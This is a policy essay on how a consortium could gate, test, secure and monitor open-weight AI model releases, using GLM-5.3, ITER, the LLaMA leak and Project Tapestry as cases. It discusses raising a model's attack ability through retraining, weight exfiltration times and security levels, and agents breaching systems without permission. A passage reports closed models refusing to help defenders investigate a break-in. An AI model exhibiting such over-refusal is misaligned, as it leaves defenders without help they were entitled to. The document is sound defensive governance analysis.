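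Z.ai says it published the weights once it had completed its safety evaluation and release preparations. But it had announced the two-week delay at the start, and the weights came out exactly two weeks later. The tests may have gone to plan, but outsiders can't tell because the accompanying model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists scores on 16 tests of ability and no results from the safety evaluation. Before testing begins, a consortium should publish the result that would allow a release, so that anyone can check whether the model achieved it.

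Two weeks is also a short time for outside testing, since CAISI finished its report on the previous model, GLM-5.2, three weeks after that model came out.

A delay can still help if people use it to repair software. noze's *GLM-5.3*, an article on an Italian technology site, cites Z.ai's public register of flaws to report that Z.ai and its partners had disclosed 53 flaws by 18 August, ten days before the weights came out, and were keeping the other 2,383 confidential. Flaws are usually kept confidential because the software's maintainers need more time to fix them. If most were still unrepaired on 28 August, attackers got the model before defenders had finished using their head start. A better trigger for release would be repairing, say, 90% of the most serious flaws, with a maximum wait in case some maintainers never respond.

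The model card also shows why delaying GLM-5.3 could not have prevented others from developing similar hacking ability. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its improvements came from further training. On one set of 869 attack-development tasks, GLM-5.2 completed 39 within six hours and GLM-5.3 completed 130. Z.ai had already published GLM-5.2's weights in June, so anyone with a similar training method and enough computing power could have made much the same improvement. This is good evidence that open weights should be judged by what retraining could achieve. It also suggests that a worst-case test needs a generous budget, because Z.ai's engineers wrote that hacking ability had grown faster than they expected.

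Z.ai kept one check on GLM-5.3 after publishing it. Companies with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review before they can offer the model as a service to others, and noze reports that Z.ai decides what the review covers. A few very large companies might cooperate, but the review won't restrain criminals, because they won't apply for it.

The two-week delay was better than publishing GLM-5.3 immediately. But Z.ai chose the testers, judged the results and made the final decision, and nobody outside the company could block the release.

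### The French regulator's hold point at ITER

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building it together. A council of their representatives oversees the work but can't decide on its own when some of the riskiest steps may begin.

The reactor's central component is a ring-shaped steel chamber made of nine sectors, each weighing about 440 tonnes. Once workers weld the sectors together, it is extremely difficult to take them apart or correct a mistake in the design around them. France's nuclear regulator, then called the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), had therefore made the start of this assembly a hold point, which only ASN could lift.

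In January 2022, ASN refused to lift the hold point. It wanted better evidence that the shielding would protect workers from radiation. More shielding might make the building heavier, so ASN also wanted proof that the concrete base could carry the load. Some sectors had also arrived slightly out of shape, and the project had to show that it could still weld them properly.

The seven partners gave up the power to overrule ASN in their 2006 agreement. The agreement gives ITER many of the legal immunities of an international organisation, but Article 14 requires it to obey French law on nuclear safety and licensing. To change that, the partners would have needed to amend the treaty, with France's approval as host. ASN's commissioners served single six-year terms, so they didn't have to seek reappointment, and none of the partners paid them to deliver a reactor.

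The hold point barred welding, but it didn't stop the project from lowering the first large section, which included one of the sectors, into the reactor pit in May 2022. Later that year, engineers found cracks in cooling pipes and confirmed that the sectors needed repairs. They lifted the section out in July 2023. A consortium should therefore define a hold point broadly enough to cover preparations that would be hard to undo. For example, sending copies of a model to download sites before the final decision would make it both possible and tempting to publish early.

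ITER's managers had planned to start the machine in 2025. In July 2024, they announced that they expected research to begin in 2034, at an estimated extra cost of about €5 billion. ASN's refusal accounts for only part of the delay and extra cost. The pandemic had slowed the work, and the faulty parts would have needed repairs anyway. If the project had welded the sectors in 2022, some of those repairs might have been far harder.

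ITER shows that rival governments will accept an outside veto if it is a condition of taking part. Copying this arrangement for AI would be harder because an engineer can move model weights to another country in an afternoon, while a 440-tonne reactor sector can't be quietly moved to avoid French law. The outside authority therefore needs control over the machine that holds the weights as well as a clause in the contract. AI also has no equivalent of ASN. The EU's AI Office receives a safety report before some releases, but the developer doesn't have to wait for approval.

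### Five gates for one model

The hypothetical consortium of a start-up, a chipmaker, a software company, a university and a public laboratory now plans a large general model. Its contract sets up a safety board, gives a neutral body custody of the weights and names a national AI security institute as the outside authority. The members also appoint a three-person appeal panel before training starts. The model has to pass five gates.

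| Gate | Evidence | Who decides | Deadline | If nobody decides | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training plan | Data sources, filters, computing estimate, listed dangers and their limits | Safety board | 30 days | Training doesn't start | Members can revise the plan or go to the panel |
| Check during training | Scores of partly trained versions, security review | Safety board | 10 days | Training may run for 10 more days, then stops | Panel, within 5 days |
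| Worst-case tests | Reports from two outside teams that have retrained the model | Safety board | 8 weeks to test, 2 to decide | Nobody gets wider access | Panel, within 3 weeks |
| Limited access | Records of hosted use, reports from vetted users, repairs to flawed software | Safety board | 8 weeks | Hosted access continues unchanged | Users can challenge a refusal of access |
| Publication | The exact file, all earlier reports, an updated comparison with other models | Safety board and institute, both of which must agree | 4 weeks | Weights stay private and reserve members take over the board's decision | Panel, during a 2-week wait before publication |

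The default when nobody decides depends on whether the next step can be undone. Training can continue for a few days without a decision because the consortium can still delete a private model. Pausing would also be expensive. If a 150-day training run costs €60 million, ten idle days waste €4 million. Publication always requires an explicit decision because it can't be undone.

In its first plan, the consortium proposes to train the model on thousands of practice tasks in which it finds and repairs software flaws. When Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, the model's ability to exploit them grew even faster, so the board approves the plan on condition that engineers measure attack ability separately. The contract also requires that the model score no more than 35 out of 100 for attack ability after retraining. The members consider a score of 40 dangerous for open weights, and the 5-point margin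 allows for better attack tools in future.

Testers check the model halfway through the main training run and again before the practice tasks. The practice tasks should have their own check because all of GLM-5.3's gains came at that stage. The model scores 12 on the first check and 19 on the second. The board would pause training at a score of 25, so the work continues.

### A failed test

The finished model scores 31, which is within the limit. Two outside teams then retrain it as an attacker might. One team raises its score to 33, and the other, which has better practice tasks, raises it to 42. The board uses the higher score because attackers need only one method that works, and because averaging would let the consortium lower the result by hiring a weak second team.

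The model has failed. Within five days, the board sends the members and the institute a written refusal that names the test, the score and the limit. The start-up appeals because the second team spent €3 million, although the contract set the attacker's budget at €2 million. This is a fair complaint about procedure, so the panel orders a new test on the smaller budget. The model scores 39 and fails again.

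The members can now try to repair the model or publish something else. Training it to refuse attack requests would be cheap but easy to reverse. The engineers try returning to the version saved before the practice tasks. Its score falls back to 19 before any retraining, but still reaches 38 afterward, because an attacker can supply the missing practice. Starting again with stricter data filters might work, but it would cost another €60 million and take five months.

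The members decide to publish a smaller version with 70 billion parameters. The engineers trained it partly on the full model's answers, so it may have some of the same abilities, and the board treats it as a new model. It scores 27 after retraining and passes.

For the next eight weeks, hospitals, universities and software maintainers use the smaller model through a hosted service. This reveals ordinary mistakes, but little about deliberate misuse of the weights, because users can't retrain the model there. One hospital notices that the model sometimes mistranslates drug doses. The engineers correct this with further training, which triggers another round of tests. Concordia AI and Z.ai also recommend retesting whatever a change in training may have affected, instead of relying on old results.

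The board and the institute approve publication, and a two-week wait begins. During the wait, any tester or any two board members can take the approval to the panel. The wait is needed because a challenge to an approval, unlike a challenge to a refusal, has to come before the weights are out. EU procurement law similarly requires public bodies, in general, to wait at least ten days between choosing a supplier and signing the contract. Nobody challenges the approval, and the smaller model comes out 32 weeks after the full one finished training.

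The full model remains available through a monitored service, and the board reviews its refusal after six months. By then an unrelated developer has published a model that scores 41 when the same testers retrain it. The founding contract lets the board and the institute approve a release above the limit if another open model at least as dangerous has been public for three months, but they must publish their reasons. They wait until the three months have passed and then approve the release.

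This exception is sensible because, without it, the public would go without a model it had paid for while attackers used the rival's. But it also lets the least careful developer in the world eventually decide what the consortium publishes. The three-month wait at least stops the consortium from rushing to match a release the week it appears.

### Would the consortium always be late?

Even a model that passes every gate at the first attempt might not come out until 24 weeks after training ends. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June and GLM-5.3 on 28 August, about ten weeks apart, so a competitor could release two new models while the consortium waited. If a model's value to users halves every six months, it would lose nearly half its value during a 24-week wait.

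Delaying a release may also protect nobody if another developer releases a comparable model. Özcan and colleagues describe how Anthropic warned in 2025 that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published an open model that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks didn't measure the danger Anthropic was worried about, so the two models may not have been equally risky. But if they were, Anthropic's caution did little to protect anyone except its own customers.

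Withholding a model can also hurt defenders. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models, because the safeguards on American models made them refuse to help.

The best reply is to make the wait depend on the danger. Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend the most intensive tests for open models that surpass the best closed ones, standard tests for those that match them, and simpler tests for those well behind. Testers could also start work during training. If early checks showed that a model was far below an existing open model on every listed danger, the consortium could skip the limited-access stage and finish in eight weeks. Tests would take four weeks, the decision two and the final wait two. The model would then lose about a fifth of its value instead of nearly half.

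Most European models would probably qualify for this faster route. It would not help a consortium that reached the frontier, because its model would need the full tests just when being first mattered most. Releasing smaller versions during the tests would help, and a model that handled 24 European languages well might keep its value longer than a general-purpose rival. But a start-up that joined to sell products built on the best open model would still have good reason to be disappointed. Members that can't accept the delay should find that out at the first gate, before anyone has paid for the training.

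Deadlines can also weaken scrutiny, because a board with two weeks left and an incomplete report may approve a model to avoid looking obstructive. The contract should let testers pause the deadline if the consortium is late in giving them the weights or records they need, and publish how many days each party took.

### Capture by rivals or governments

Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Companies that sell closed models, as OpenAI does, lose customers when a good free one appears, so Brockman had an interest in saying this, but the warning may still have been correct.

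The evidence at the time was mixed. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in British and American tests, Kimi K3 failed in all 41 tasks to run code of its own choosing on the target, which was the most serious result. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in an average of 20 tasks. This suggests that some of the alarm about open models was exaggerated. But GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on the same benchmark in Z.ai's tests, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3, so the earlier result was already a poor guide to the new model.

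A safety board should respond to a warning like Brockman's by running a test. Nobody who owns shares in a company that sells AI models, or has worked for one in the past two years, should sit on the board. The rule has to apply to companies that publish open models too, since they gain from a lenient decision. A refusal to release a model should lapse at each six-monthly review unless the board renews it with current evidence.

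These rules make capture harder, but they also shrink the pool of experts, because many of the people who know how to retrain a frontier model learned it at a company that sells one. Experts with no financial interest can also have strong views. Özcan and colleagues compare reports on AI and biological weapons by the US National Academies and the RAND Corporation. Both concluded that AI could not yet design and produce a weapon without human expertise. But the National Academies looked mainly at specialised biological tools and found less cause for alarm, while RAND looked at general language models and considered the danger much more urgent. Whoever chose the board's biologist might therefore influence its decisions without breaking any rule. The board should include people from both traditions and publish its dissenting opinions.

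Political capture is harder to prevent. ASN was independent of the ministers who wanted ITER to succeed, but the British AI Security Institute is part of a government department, and its American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department. A government could tell its institute to block a model to keep the technology from a rival country, or to approve one that a minister had already promised.

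The consortium could name institutes from two countries. Either could stop publication for 60 days, but both would have to agree to keep the weights private for longer, so one government could delay a release but not ban it permanently. This is a weakness if one institute is right about a danger and the other is under pressure to ignore it. The safety board would still have to approve the release, so it could refuse even after the 60 days. A host country can also seize the machines or pass a law, and no contract between researchers will stop it. ITER's partners accepted French authority because they trusted ASN to judge nuclear safety, and governments have had little time to build that kind of trust in an AI institute.

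### Tests that go out of date

A contract signed in 2026 might name a test that is useless by 2028. GLM-5.3's scores show how this can happen. On CyberGym, a benchmark for finding software flaws, it scored 84.5% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.6%. On ExploitBench, which measures the ability to turn flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5%. A board that relied only on CyberGym would have thought the two models about equally dangerous. It would also have seen little change since GLM-5.2, which scored 77.2% on CyberGym, although attack ability had more than doubled.

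The contract should therefore describe the harm it is meant to prevent, such as helping someone with little training break into a hospital's network, and let independent testers choose how to measure it. They could review the tests every six months and whenever another developer reports an unexpected new ability. Özcan and colleagues point to the scientific advisory board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which regularly examines whether advances in chemistry affect the treaty. This lets the experts update their understanding of the threat without changing the treaty.

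A written description of harm is more open to interpretation than a numerical limit. Suppose testers replace a hacking test on which the limit was 35. They have to choose an equivalent score on the new test, and a lenient choice would weaken the rule without any vote. They can reduce this risk by running both tests on several existing models. If a model that scored 35 on the old test scores 50 on the new one, 50 is a reasonable starting point for the new limit. But this won't work if every recent model gets nearly full marks on the old test.

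A release review can only test for dangers that someone has thought of, and it may leave out some of those. Concordia AI and Z.ai's framework doesn't cover whether open release increases the risk of losing control of AI, because they found no substantial evidence that it does, though they say they will add it if that changes. Waiting for evidence would be reasonable for a hosted model, which its developer can withdraw. A consortium that waited might find the evidence in the behaviour of a model it had already published and could not recall.

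## Protecting weights before release and responding to misuse afterwards

A safety board can withhold a model only while nobody outside the consortium has a copy. If someone steals the weights during testing and leaks them, the public gets a version with any flaws the testers had just discovered, and defenders get no warning.

### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023, Meta invited researchers to apply to download the weights of its LLaMA language models under a non-commercial licence. On 3 March someone posted a copy on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that others promptly put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face, and that Meta filed takedown requests.

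Two US senators wrote to Meta in June 2023 to complain that its vetting appeared to have been minimal, according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023). They also noted that Meta had let researchers download the model instead of centralising access to it. The downloads were probably the bigger mistake, because even with careful vetting, one wrongly approved applicant could leak the model.

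The leaker also left in an identifier that Meta used to trace leaks, according to Analytics India Magazine, but the file was still available days later. An identifier can help a developer punish a leaker, which may deter some people, but it can't recover the leaked weights.

LLaMA was too weak to do the damage that worries governments in 2026, so the leak is better evidence of how quickly a developer can lose control of its weights than of the harm that follows. A consortium should also make sure nobody gains by leaking. In the earlier example, the board could approve a model above the limit once an equally dangerous open model had been public for three months. The contract should exclude leaked copies of the consortium's own model from this exception, or an impatient member could leak the weights and wait out the three months. After a leak, the board could still give defenders monitored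 access immediately, since attackers would already have the weights.

### How secure is a shared supercomputer?

The most widely used scale for weight security comes from RAND (2024), an American research organisation. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights and defined five security levels based on which attackers each level should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures |
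|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Dedicated machines, software that lets staff use weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of security |
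| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

A well-run academic supercomputer could plausibly reach SL2. Reaching a higher level is difficult because people at many universities log in remotely and run their own programs on it. In May 2020, attackers used stolen login details to break into academic supercomputers in several European countries, and some centres had to cut off outside access while they investigated.

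SL2 doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A consortium's insiders include staff on loan from competing companies. A centre could probably reach SL3 by giving the consortium a separate part of the machine, with its own storage and logins, and requiring two people to approve any copy of the weights. Other scientists would then be unable to use that hardware, even when it was idle.

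SL4 is unrealistic for the machine as a whole. A 400-billion-parameter model, stored at two bytes per parameter, takes up 800 gigabytes. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy it in about 11 minutes. A hardware limit of one megabyte a second would make the theft take more than nine days, which might give the operators time to notice. But at that speed, a climate scientist would need about three years to download 100 terabytes of results.

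Leading companies may not be much further ahead. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts them at roughly SL3. It also mentions a reported breach in April, when unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through access the company had given a contractor.

SL2 may be enough for a model that is well behind the frontier and due for publication in two months, because a thief would gain little. A model that the board might withhold permanently needs at least SL3, and a consortium shouldn't use a shared academic machine to train a model that a powerful state would try hard to steal. Someone outside the centre should check its security level. A later RAND study of how to enforce AI security describes one option, an industry body that certifies its members.

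In 2024 RAND said that nobody could yet achieve SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of requirements meant to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. The requirements would keep weights in enclaves, each inside a single building, and limit how fast data could leave. Larger transfers would travel on encrypted physical drives. The paper acknowledges that these restrictions might make it infeasible to train one model across distant sites.

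Protecting the weights does not protect the know-how that produced them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to training techniques, some of which a person can pass on in a short conversation. A fully open consortium normally publishes its methods, so if the board withholds a model, it should also decide whether publishing those methods would let someone else rebuild the model.

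### Project Tapestry

Some organisations want to train a model together without sending their data abroad. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition with more than 200 members, launched Project Tapestry in 2026 to let them do so. Project Tapestry (2026) describes the method in a reference document. A coordinator sends a shared model to every site, and each site trains the entire model on its own data for hundreds or thousands of steps. It then returns only the changes to the weights. In its simplest form, the coordinator combines them as

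*W*′ = *W* + *a*₁(*W*₁ − *W*) + *a*₂(*W*₂ − *W*) + …

where *W* is the shared model, *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the versions trained at two sites, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the importance given to each. The coordinator sends the new model, *W*′, back to every site and the cycle repeats.

The sites exchange weights infrequently because ordinary connections are slow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* calculates that at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second, keeping each exchange under ten minutes would limit a model to about 600 million parameters.

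Tapestry completed its first tests on 1 September 2026, with four sites across India, Australia and the United States. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* reports that the sites trained and tuned shared models without moving any training data. Halving the number of merges while keeping the total training the same made the result about a third worse. The Indian site had more computing and network capacity than the Australian one, so it finished early and merged only a couple of its partner's updates. Sites could keep training when a partner disconnected. The project also tried to adapt a model to local culture, which changed its answers to surveys of values but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use.

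These tests show that the method can work between separate institutions, but they have not yet shown that it can produce a frontier model. The AI Alliance hopes to have a small model trained from scratch by the end of 2026 and to attempt a frontier-scale one from summer 2027, if it finds enough money, data and computing power.

### Every site can publish the model

Storing each site's data locally does not keep the weights secret, because every site has a complete and recent copy of the model after each merge.

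Suppose a project has four sites. Two have a 1% chance of leaking the weights before release, one has a 2% chance and the last has a 20% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.80 ≈ 23%

Halving the risk at all three of the safer sites would reduce the overall risk only to about 22%, while halving the risk at the weakest site would reduce it to about 14%. The project should therefore spend its security budget on the weakest site, although that site's owners may not want the help.

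Even a perfectly secure site can publish the model on purpose. If the safety board refuses a release, a government that has promised its voters an open model could order its national laboratory to publish anyway. The release decision then depends on the site that is least secure or least willing to follow the board's decision, whatever the voting rules are.

Tapestry's designers want to make it hard to take a model away from a participant. At the project's first workshop, Christopher Nguyễn of the software company Aitomatic called this principle "anti-capture". According to AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry Workshop Report*, he said that "you can't participate and then have things yanked from you". This is a reasonable response to companies that change their terms, but a safety board sometimes needs the power to take a model away. The workshop also discussed letting the project review each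 site's changes and roll them back. That would remove a bad contribution from the shared model but would not change any site's own copy.

Ownership makes the problem worse. In Project Tapestry's *Tapestry Consortium Training PoC*, a small demonstration program, the coordinator governs one shared model and each participant owns its own version. A participant that published its version would also publish most of the shared model.

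The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* still has time to address this. Its technical website makes a provisional work group responsible for defining threats and technical protections. The simplest rule would be to treat each distribution of weights as a release. Testers couldn't spend eight weeks on every merge, but they could run quick automated tests and stop sending out new versions when a model's score for a dangerous ability reached an early-warning threshold.

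### Central training, split models and encryption

Training on one machine leaves the project with one site to secure and one operator to supervise. But members have to send their data there, which the law may forbid for hospital records or government archives. The host country also gains power over the project, and computing at the other members' sites goes unused. A consortium that expects to reach the frontier should accept these drawbacks. One that is well behind the frontier can reasonably choose Tapestry's approach, because a leak would add little risk.

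The usual method of sharing only part of the model at a time doesn't improve security, because each site still has the whole model. *Towards a Distributed Free Lunch* describes how sites can exchange different parts of the weights in turn, which greatly reduces the peak load on the network.

A project could instead give each site only some of the model's layers, so that no site could run it alone. But the sites could secretly combine their layers, and training would require them to exchange intermediate results for every token. If the model passed 16,384 two-byte numbers between layers, training on 15 trillion tokens would send about 490 petabytes across each split and the same amount back. Over 100 days, this would fill nine connections of 100 gigabits a second. Training a complete 800-gigabyte copy at each site and merging the copies 500 times would move less than a thousandth as much data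 to and from each site.

Encryption can hide the sites' contributions from the coordinator. Under secure aggregation, one site might add a random number to its update while another subtracts the same number, so the total is correct but neither update is readable. *Privacy-Preserving FL for Agent Systems* (2026) recommends such methods for organisations that want to learn from one another's records without revealing them. Every site that receives the merged model can still read it. Hiding individual updates also makes it harder to identify which site has sabotaged the model.

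Confidential computing is more promising, because it keeps weights encrypted until they are inside a protected processor. RAND's experts strongly supported it, though it wasn't ready for full-scale use in 2024. Thiergart and colleagues found that gaps remained in 2026, and that commercial chipmakers don't promise protection against physical attacks. The lack of physical protection is a serious problem for a consortium, because an uncooperative site has physical control of its own chips.

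### What a consortium can do after publication

Good documentation helps users choose a suitable model and check that they have the version the testers examined. A safe file format can also protect them from malware in altered copies. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* describes Hugging Face's Safetensors format, which stores weights without letting the file run code on the user's machine. The format can't prevent someone from retraining the model to give dangerous advice and saving the altered version as another Safetensors file.

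The consortium also needs a public contact for reports, with staff who must reply by a deadline. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes systems that take reports from users, victims and companies, and its working definition of an incident includes near misses. But many victims won't know that AI was involved, and someone defrauded by a well-written message can't tell which model wrote it.

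Altered copies of a model are easy to trace only if the changes are small. A digital fingerprint identifies only exact copies, because changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Investigators can recognise many retrained versions by comparing weights, but only if they can get the file, which they can't do when a criminal keeps it on a private machine. Before release, the consortium could put a different hidden mark in each copy it hands out, as Meta did. This doesn't work after release, because everyone downloads the same file.

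Hosting sites can remove versions of a model made for crime, which makes them harder for casual users to find. A consortium should agree on a contact at each major site before it publishes the weights. Removal would not have contained the LLaMA leak, because the link on 4chan led to a torrent, which lets people download a file from one another without a central site.

A corrected version of a model helps only those who install it. Companies often neglect updates even when they are the ones at risk. RAND mentions that a break-in at the password company LastPass began with a flaw whose fix had been available for more than two years. Model users have another reason to delay, since an update may spoil the changes they have made for their own work. Attackers may also compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

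Defenders benefit most from access before publication, though Z.ai's two-week head start may have been too short to repair most of the flaws its partners had found. Open weights can also help defenders after release. NVIDIA reports that GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face analyse more than 17,000 actions by an intruder and contain the break-in. A consortium could reserve some computing time for hospitals and other defenders that can't afford to run a large model in an emergency.

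### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia and dozens of other companies launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026 to build open security tools, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026). By August the alliance had more than 120 members. Members had contributed tools for controlling what AI agents can do, recording their actions and finding flaws in software, according to Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. These tools protect people who install them but can't restrain an attacker who leaves them out.

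The alliance's proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is more relevant to incidents after release. Members would have to report certain incidents and near misses, such as an agent entering another organisation's system without permission. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) gives the main deadlines: a confidential report within four business days, a preliminary public report within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90 days. Members would also preserve records of what the agent did. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data.

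An open-weight developer has no such records, because its users run the model themselves. SAFE could give a consortium information it would otherwise lack. The consortium could require its members to join SAFE and to send the consortium any report involving its model, and it could ask commercial hosts to do the same.

SAFE is still a draft. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares it to NASA's confidential aviation reporting system and promises a focus on learning instead of blame. But Axios reports that the plan includes no formal legal protection for companies that disclose embarrassing details. Some companies may therefore report as little as they can, and criminals won't report anything. Many of the alliance's members sell or depend on open models, and it campaigns against blanket restrictions on them, so a safety board shouldn't rely on the alliance alone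 to judge whether a release has caused harm.

The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry group, distinguishes formal incident reports from voluntary information sharing, which can cover early findings and emerging threats. A consortium needs both. An engineer should be able to warn the testers about a suspicion the same day, without first proving that it meets the definition of an incident.

### Who pays when the grant ends

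Misuse can begin years after the last grant payment, when the engineers have left and the consortium may no longer exist. RAND includes funding for rapid incident response even at SL2. At Tapestry's workshop, Antoine Bosselut of the Apertus project recommended building data and testing systems that would also serve a second and third model. But someone still needs to be responsible for the first model if no second one is funded.

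The consortium should set aside money for responding to misuse before it releases the weights. Suppose a small response team costs $700,000 a year, and tests and computing cost another $300,000. Five years would cost $5 million, and another $2 million could pay for a corrected version in an emergency. The $7 million total would be 0.35% of a $2 billion model's budget, but almost 5% of OMAI's $152 million. Smaller projects could share a response team, as they could for testing.

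The neutral body that owns the weights, or the public funder, should hold this reserve in a separate account. Otherwise, if the project ran late, its managers would be tempted to spend the money on training. The safety board should not approve publication until the full amount is in the account.

The contract should also name a successor, such as a supercomputing centre or a national cybersecurity agency, that has agreed in writing to take over if the consortium closes or stops answering reports. The successor would need the training records, the test results, the right to publish corrected versions and enough computing time to make them. Naming a ministry would achieve little if nobody there knew how to retrain the model. After five years, the successor could end the service if few people still used the model, or ask the funder for more money if many did.

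### Using incident reports to set the next limit

Incident reports should affect what the consortium publishes next. In the earlier example, the members considered an attack score of 40 dangerous and allowed a 5-point margin for better attack tools. If *H* is the dangerous score and *m* is the margin, the limit is

*L* = *H* − *m* = 40 − 5 = 35

The consortium published a smaller model that scored 27 after retraining. Suppose a gang later uses it to break into a hospital network. Testers repeat the attack with the gang's tools, and the model scores 36. That is 9 points above the worst-case test result, so the margin of 5 was too small. Raising the margin to 9 lowers the next model's limit from 35 to 31, so a new model that scores 33 will now fail.

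The testers might instead find that the gang added nothing and did the damage with a model that still scored 27. In that case the margin was adequate, but the members were wrong to think that models became dangerous only at 40. They should lower *H* even if the gang could have used another developer's model, because the incident shows how much damage a model with that score can do.

A lack of reports is much weaker evidence. If each incident has a 10% chance of being reported to the consortium, 20 incidents would all go unreported about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). The founding contract should therefore let the board lower a limit within, say, 30 days of a confirmed report, but raise one only when new tests or better defences justify it.
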